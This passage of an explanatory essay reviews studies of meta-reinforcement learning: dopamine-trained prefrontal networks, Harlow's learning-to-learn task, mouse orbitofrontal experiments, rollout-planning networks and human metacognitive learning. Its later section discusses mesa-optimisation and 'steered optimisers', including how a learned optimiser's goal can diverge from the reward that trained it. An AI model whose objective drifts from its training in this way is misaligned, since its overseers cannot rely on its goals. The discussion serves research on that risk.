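The simulation could also explain the puzzling brain scans from the original two-step study, in which the signal in the ventral striatum reflected predictions from planning. In the model, the value V in the prediction error comes from the network's own output, so once the network has learned how the task works, the errors reflect that learning too. In the one network analysed, a planner's errors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's errors. The part of the model-free errors that did not overlap with the planner's accounted for almost none. This matches the human results only partly, because people's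 choices and brain signals both showed a mixture of planning and model-free learning.

The network may also have produced the planner's choices without planning. Only two arrangements of reward occurred, so it could have learned to choose B whenever it recognised that blue was good, the strategy that Akam, Costa and Dayan described. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both versions of the task might become familiar over time. They also report that a detailed analysis of the rats' choices rules out one alternative model-free mechanism, but this doesn't show that the network predicts where B leads. Swapping the destinations of A and B while holding the network's connections fixed would help to show whether it does.

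### Learning to learn about new objects

Another simulation avoids the problem of familiar situations. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The monkeys got a new pair every six trials. At first they learned each pair slowly, but after a lot of practice they needed only one trial to learn which object covered the food.

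Wang and colleagues turned this into a task with pictures on a simulated screen, and 14 of their 50 networks learned to do it as well as possible. When tested with fixed connections on pictures they had never seen, these networks guessed on the first trial and were almost always right from the second trial onwards. They could not have stored the value of any picture in advance, so they had learned how to use the result of the first choice. They could do this without forecasting, by choosing the same picture again if it was rewarded and switching if it wasn't. This simulation shows learning about something new most clearly, but it is therefore poor evidence of planning. The simulation that looks most like planning used situations that the network knew well.

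In the model, dopamine can have a second role as an input that indicates whether the network has just received a reward, though the taste of the juice could provide the same information. When the researchers altered the dopamine signal in a version that used it as an input, the network's choices shifted even though its connections were fixed. The shifts matched those in rats whose dopamine signals experimenters had blocked or stimulated. In Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' experiments, such manipulations did not change the later choices of mice, which fits the version in which the network receives information about reward directly rather than through dopamine. Since one version or the other can fit either result, these experiments do little to test the theory as a whole.

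The theory that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to behave like a planner makes a riskier prediction: interfering with brief dopamine signals during early training should prevent this behaviour from developing. But the result would be hard to interpret, because dopamine also seems to help animals learn their world models.

### A test in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the two learning processes separately in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. They trained mice to lick one of two spouts for water. On a given trial, one spout might have a 60 per cent chance of being loaded with water and the other a 10 per cent chance, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal. Over several weeks the mice got better at following recent rewards. They were therefore learning at two speeds, adjusting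 to the better side within a session and improving the way they adjusted across sessions.

The researchers looked for both in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. They used three manipulations:

| Manipulation | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block the strengthening of synapses after every choice | During 30 sessions of training | The mice learned to use recent rewards more slowly |
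| Block the strengthening of synapses after every choice | In alternate sessions, after the mice had become experts | No detectable change |
| Silence the area's activity before a choice | In about 13 per cent of trials, in expert mice | The mice largely ignored recent rewards in those trials |

The researchers stopped synapses from growing stronger by using a protein that inhibits the enzyme CaMKII when light shines on it. This left earlier synaptic changes intact. The treated mice did as well as the others for the first five days but then fell behind. The results match the theory that a slow process changes connections and a fast one relies on activity. On the removal test, the fast process kept working without the slow one, at least without the kind of synaptic change the researchers blocked.

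The match has limits. Blocking synaptic change slowed the mice's learning but did not prevent it, so other areas or other kinds of change must have contributed. Hattori and colleagues point out that short-term changes at synapses, which their method does not block, could still help expert mice from trial to trial. They did not manipulate dopamine, so they did not show that reward prediction errors drove the slow learning.

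The mice also largely went back to using recent rewards on the trials after the silencing. If the orbitofrontal cortex had held the only record of those rewards in its continuing activity, silencing it should have erased the record. Other areas probably kept a copy, and Hattori and colleagues accept that the orbitofrontal cortex works with regions that maintain and update values.

The fast process in this experiment was also a form of reinforcement, since the mice only had to favour the side that had recently been rewarded, which a model-free learner can do. The study is good evidence that slow learning in the prefrontal cortex can train a faster learner. Extending this to planning would require a task that mice cannot solve with stored values, such as finding routes to new goals in a maze with movable walkways. Experimenters could block synaptic change while mice practised on a series of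 layouts, then stop blocking it and test the mice on a new one.

### Learning when to imagine a path

Jensen and colleagues studied planning more directly by letting a recurrent network simulate a path before moving. The network had 20 seconds to find a hidden goal in a small maze and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points. The walls and the goal changed in every episode.

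At each step the network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a sequence of up to eight moves, called a rollout, which took 120 milliseconds. The network's world model predicted where each imagined move would lead. The network then received the sequence as input, along with whether the sequence had reached the goal. A rollout takes three-tenths as long as a move, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than three-tenths of a move on average.

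The researchers built in the ability to do rollouts, but the network had to learn when to do them and how to use the results. They trained it with reward over eight million episodes and then fixed its connections. After a rollout, the network was more likely to make the rollout's first move if it had reached the goal, and less likely if it had failed. The network collected fewer rewards when the researchers prevented rollouts, or kept the same number but randomised their timing, so it had learned from reward when planning was worth the time.

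In this model, reinforcement taught the network to use planning but did not create the planning mechanism. The world model learned by predicting the next position and the location of the goal. Imagined moves came from the same tendencies that guided real ones, and no part of the training specifically rewarded a rollout for being informative. Reward therefore improved the content of the rollouts only indirectly, by improving the network's ordinary choices.

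The researchers also compared the network with 94 people on the same maze task. They estimated each person's thinking time by adjusting for how long that person took to respond when the screen showed the best path. People thought longer when the goal was further away and before the first move from a new starting point, and the network did more rollouts in the same situations. But the correlation between people's thinking time and the network's tendency to do a rollout was only 0.19. Distance to the goal predicted thinking time better, with a correlation of 0.27, and after adjusting for distance, the correlation between thinking time and the network's rollout tendency fell to 0.07. So the network predicts little about people's thinking time beyond its increase with distance to the goal.

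Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from rats that repeatedly returned to a "home" well in a maze with changing walls. The rat's next move was more likely to match a replay's first step if the replay reached home without crossing a wall. This difference did not appear when the rat had to search for an unknown well. When a rat produced several replays in a row, the later ones were more likely to reach home, as if each had improved the next. But the rats may have been less likely to replay again after a success, which could explain part of this pattern.

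These findings support the planning account of replay, which the eight-arm maze experiment had called into question. The mechanism differs from Dyna's because an imagined path changes the network's current activity instead of a stored value, so it can affect the next choice without changing the connections. Jensen and colleagues say that both mechanisms could operate in the same brain, at different speeds.

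A serious difference between the network and people is that the network needed millions of training episodes, whereas people did well straight after reading the instructions. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people may already have a general method of planning that they can apply to a new task. The nested and co-equal views disagree about where this method comes from, and the network can't be used to settle this because the researchers wrote the method into the program.

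### Learning to plan by trial and error

Adults can still improve at planning with practice, and some researchers think this improvement is a kind of reinforcement, which they call metacognitive reinforcement learning. The actions are steps of planning, such as considering another option or deciding to stop planning and act. The reward is the quality of the resulting decision minus a penalty for the time and effort spent thinking.

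*What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (He and Lieder, 2023) compared 86 models of metacognitive learning, using data from 382 people in two earlier experiments. Participants planned a route through a branching diagram to collect as many points as possible. The points at each location were hidden, and participants paid to reveal them by clicking. The order of their clicks showed what each person considered before moving.

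In one experiment, the best strategy differed between groups: it was to look first at the most distant locations, at the nearest ones, or along whichever path seemed most promising. People gradually moved towards their group's best strategy. The other experiment varied the cost and benefit of planning, and its results suggested that people learned how much to plan.

The models describe a strategy as a set of weights on 56 features of a possible click, such as whether it lies on a path that already looks bad. He and Lieder compared four families of models:

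- In one, people learn how valuable each planning step is, much as a model-free learner stores the value of an action.
- In another, based on an algorithm called REINFORCE, people adjust the whole strategy after each attempt, in the direction that should increase the score minus the cost of clicking.
- In the third, people repeat the kinds of click they have made most often, as in the theory that habits come from repetition.
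- In the fourth, people don't learn.

Among the 224 people whose planning changed during the experiments, the REINFORCE models best explained about 47 per cent, the models without learning 25 per cent, those that learn the value of each step 21 per cent, and those based on habit 7 per cent. No single model did well for most people, and the most successful one was best for about 11 per cent of the learners. In that model, the person also receives an internal reward when a click reveals a better path. If someone was about to take a path worth 5 points and a click revealed one worth 8, the internal reward would be 3. But the same model without this internal reward fitted the data about equally well.

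If the REINFORCE models are right, reinforcement tunes planning in these people, so the two are nested. This does not show that reinforcement created their ability to plan, since all the participants could plan before the experiment. Clicking is also an observable action that brings new information, so people may learn by reinforcement what to look up without using the same process to control their private thoughts. For a quarter of the participants whose planning changed, the best-fitting model was one with no learning.

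### Mesa-optimisers and steered optimisers

In AI research, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the term "mesa-optimisation" for cases in which a learned model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimiser. The base optimiser is the process that trains the model. Hubinger and colleagues ask when training will produce such a model, and how its objective will differ from the one that guided the training. The second question is close to the criterion test.

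People sometimes apply the term to animals, with evolution as the base optimiser and the brain as the mesa-optimiser. Wang and colleagues' theory suggests a further level inside the brain, where dopamine is the base optimiser and the prefrontal cortex is the mesa-optimiser.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this second use describes the brain well. In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, Byrnes (2020) proposes a different category, the steered optimiser, in which reward keeps correcting what the inner learner pursues while it works, whereas a mesa-optimiser that has finished its training has only the objective that training left it with. Byrnes also doubts that a very capable optimiser would appear by itself during training. The Go program AlphaGo searches ahead because its programmers wrote the search, and by the same reasoning, evolution would have had to supply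 the brain's main learning algorithm.

This is closer to the co-equal view than to the nested one, but Byrnes treats one kind of planning as learned. He does not think that imagining a path one step at a time is part of the brain's inborn design, though people may learn it as a strategy. In Jensen and colleagues' network, by contrast, rollouts are built in and only their use is learned. A test of whether young animals can plan before they have been trained by reward would also help decide between these positions.

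The fixed networks support the opposing reading, that the inner learner is more independent than "steered" suggests. They kept learning after the process that trained them had stopped, and the expert mice did much the same when light blocked synaptic change. But both still received rewards, which indicated which choice was currently better. In the networks, at least, reward could no longer change how the learner used this information.

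The difference would appear if the world changed in a way that training had not covered. Suppose a network has been trained only on problems in which the two probabilities add up to 1, and is then given one in which the left option is rewarded 20 per cent of the time and the right 10 per cent. It would treat the rarity of rewards on the left as evidence that the right is good, so it would probably keep going back to the right. With its connections fixed, it would make the same mistake in every such problem. A steered learner would also make this mistake at first, but reward would gradually change its connections until it stopped.

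Steering can also be weak. Byrnes gives the example of a hermit who spends years trying to write clever phrases. The goal may have begun with an inborn desire for approval, but without readers, little from outside would correct it. By the criterion test, a planner's goal could then diverge from the rewards that first shaped it, even within a single brain.

### Is it more than memory?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "optimiser". *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* says the word has no general, precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimiser. *Selection vs Control* notes that the original definition covers only selection, in which a system searches through candidates for a good one, and excludes control, in which it steers towards a result as events unfold, as a thermostat does. Wang and colleagues show that their network adjusts its choices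 to rewards, but not that it compares candidates internally, so it may not be a mesa-optimiser under that definition. A network that imagines paths and becomes more likely to follow the successful ones fits the definition better, although its designers supplied the search.

On a more deflationary reading, the result is unsurprising. A network that doesn't know which lever is better can do well only by trying them and using the results to choose what to do next, so training for reward will favour networks that use their memory this way. A program that plays Pong moves the paddle according to where the ball is, and nobody says that a second learning algorithm has emerged in it. On this reading, a reward from the left lever is just another observation, and any good policy with a memory would look like a learner.

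Defenders reply that the networks do more than repeat whatever was last rewarded. Their activity tracks quantities that an ideal statistician would need, such as how quickly the rewards are changing, and they adjust their learning rate accordingly. This is a good reason to call what they do learning, but the word makes little difference to the training test, because reward shaped the connections that let the network adapt on either description. The deflationary reading is a stronger objection to the claim that reward produced a planner, because a policy with a memory can respond to its observations without forecasting anything.

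It also makes the mouse experiment more informative than the simulations. Hattori and colleagues trained networks on the same task as their mice and changed the connections only at the end of each session. Within a session, the networks could adapt only through their activity, so the successful ones had to do it that way. The mice's synapses could have changed after every lick, so the mice could have adapted from trial to trial by the same slow process that trained them. Yet blocking a major form of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex made no detectable difference once the mice were experts.
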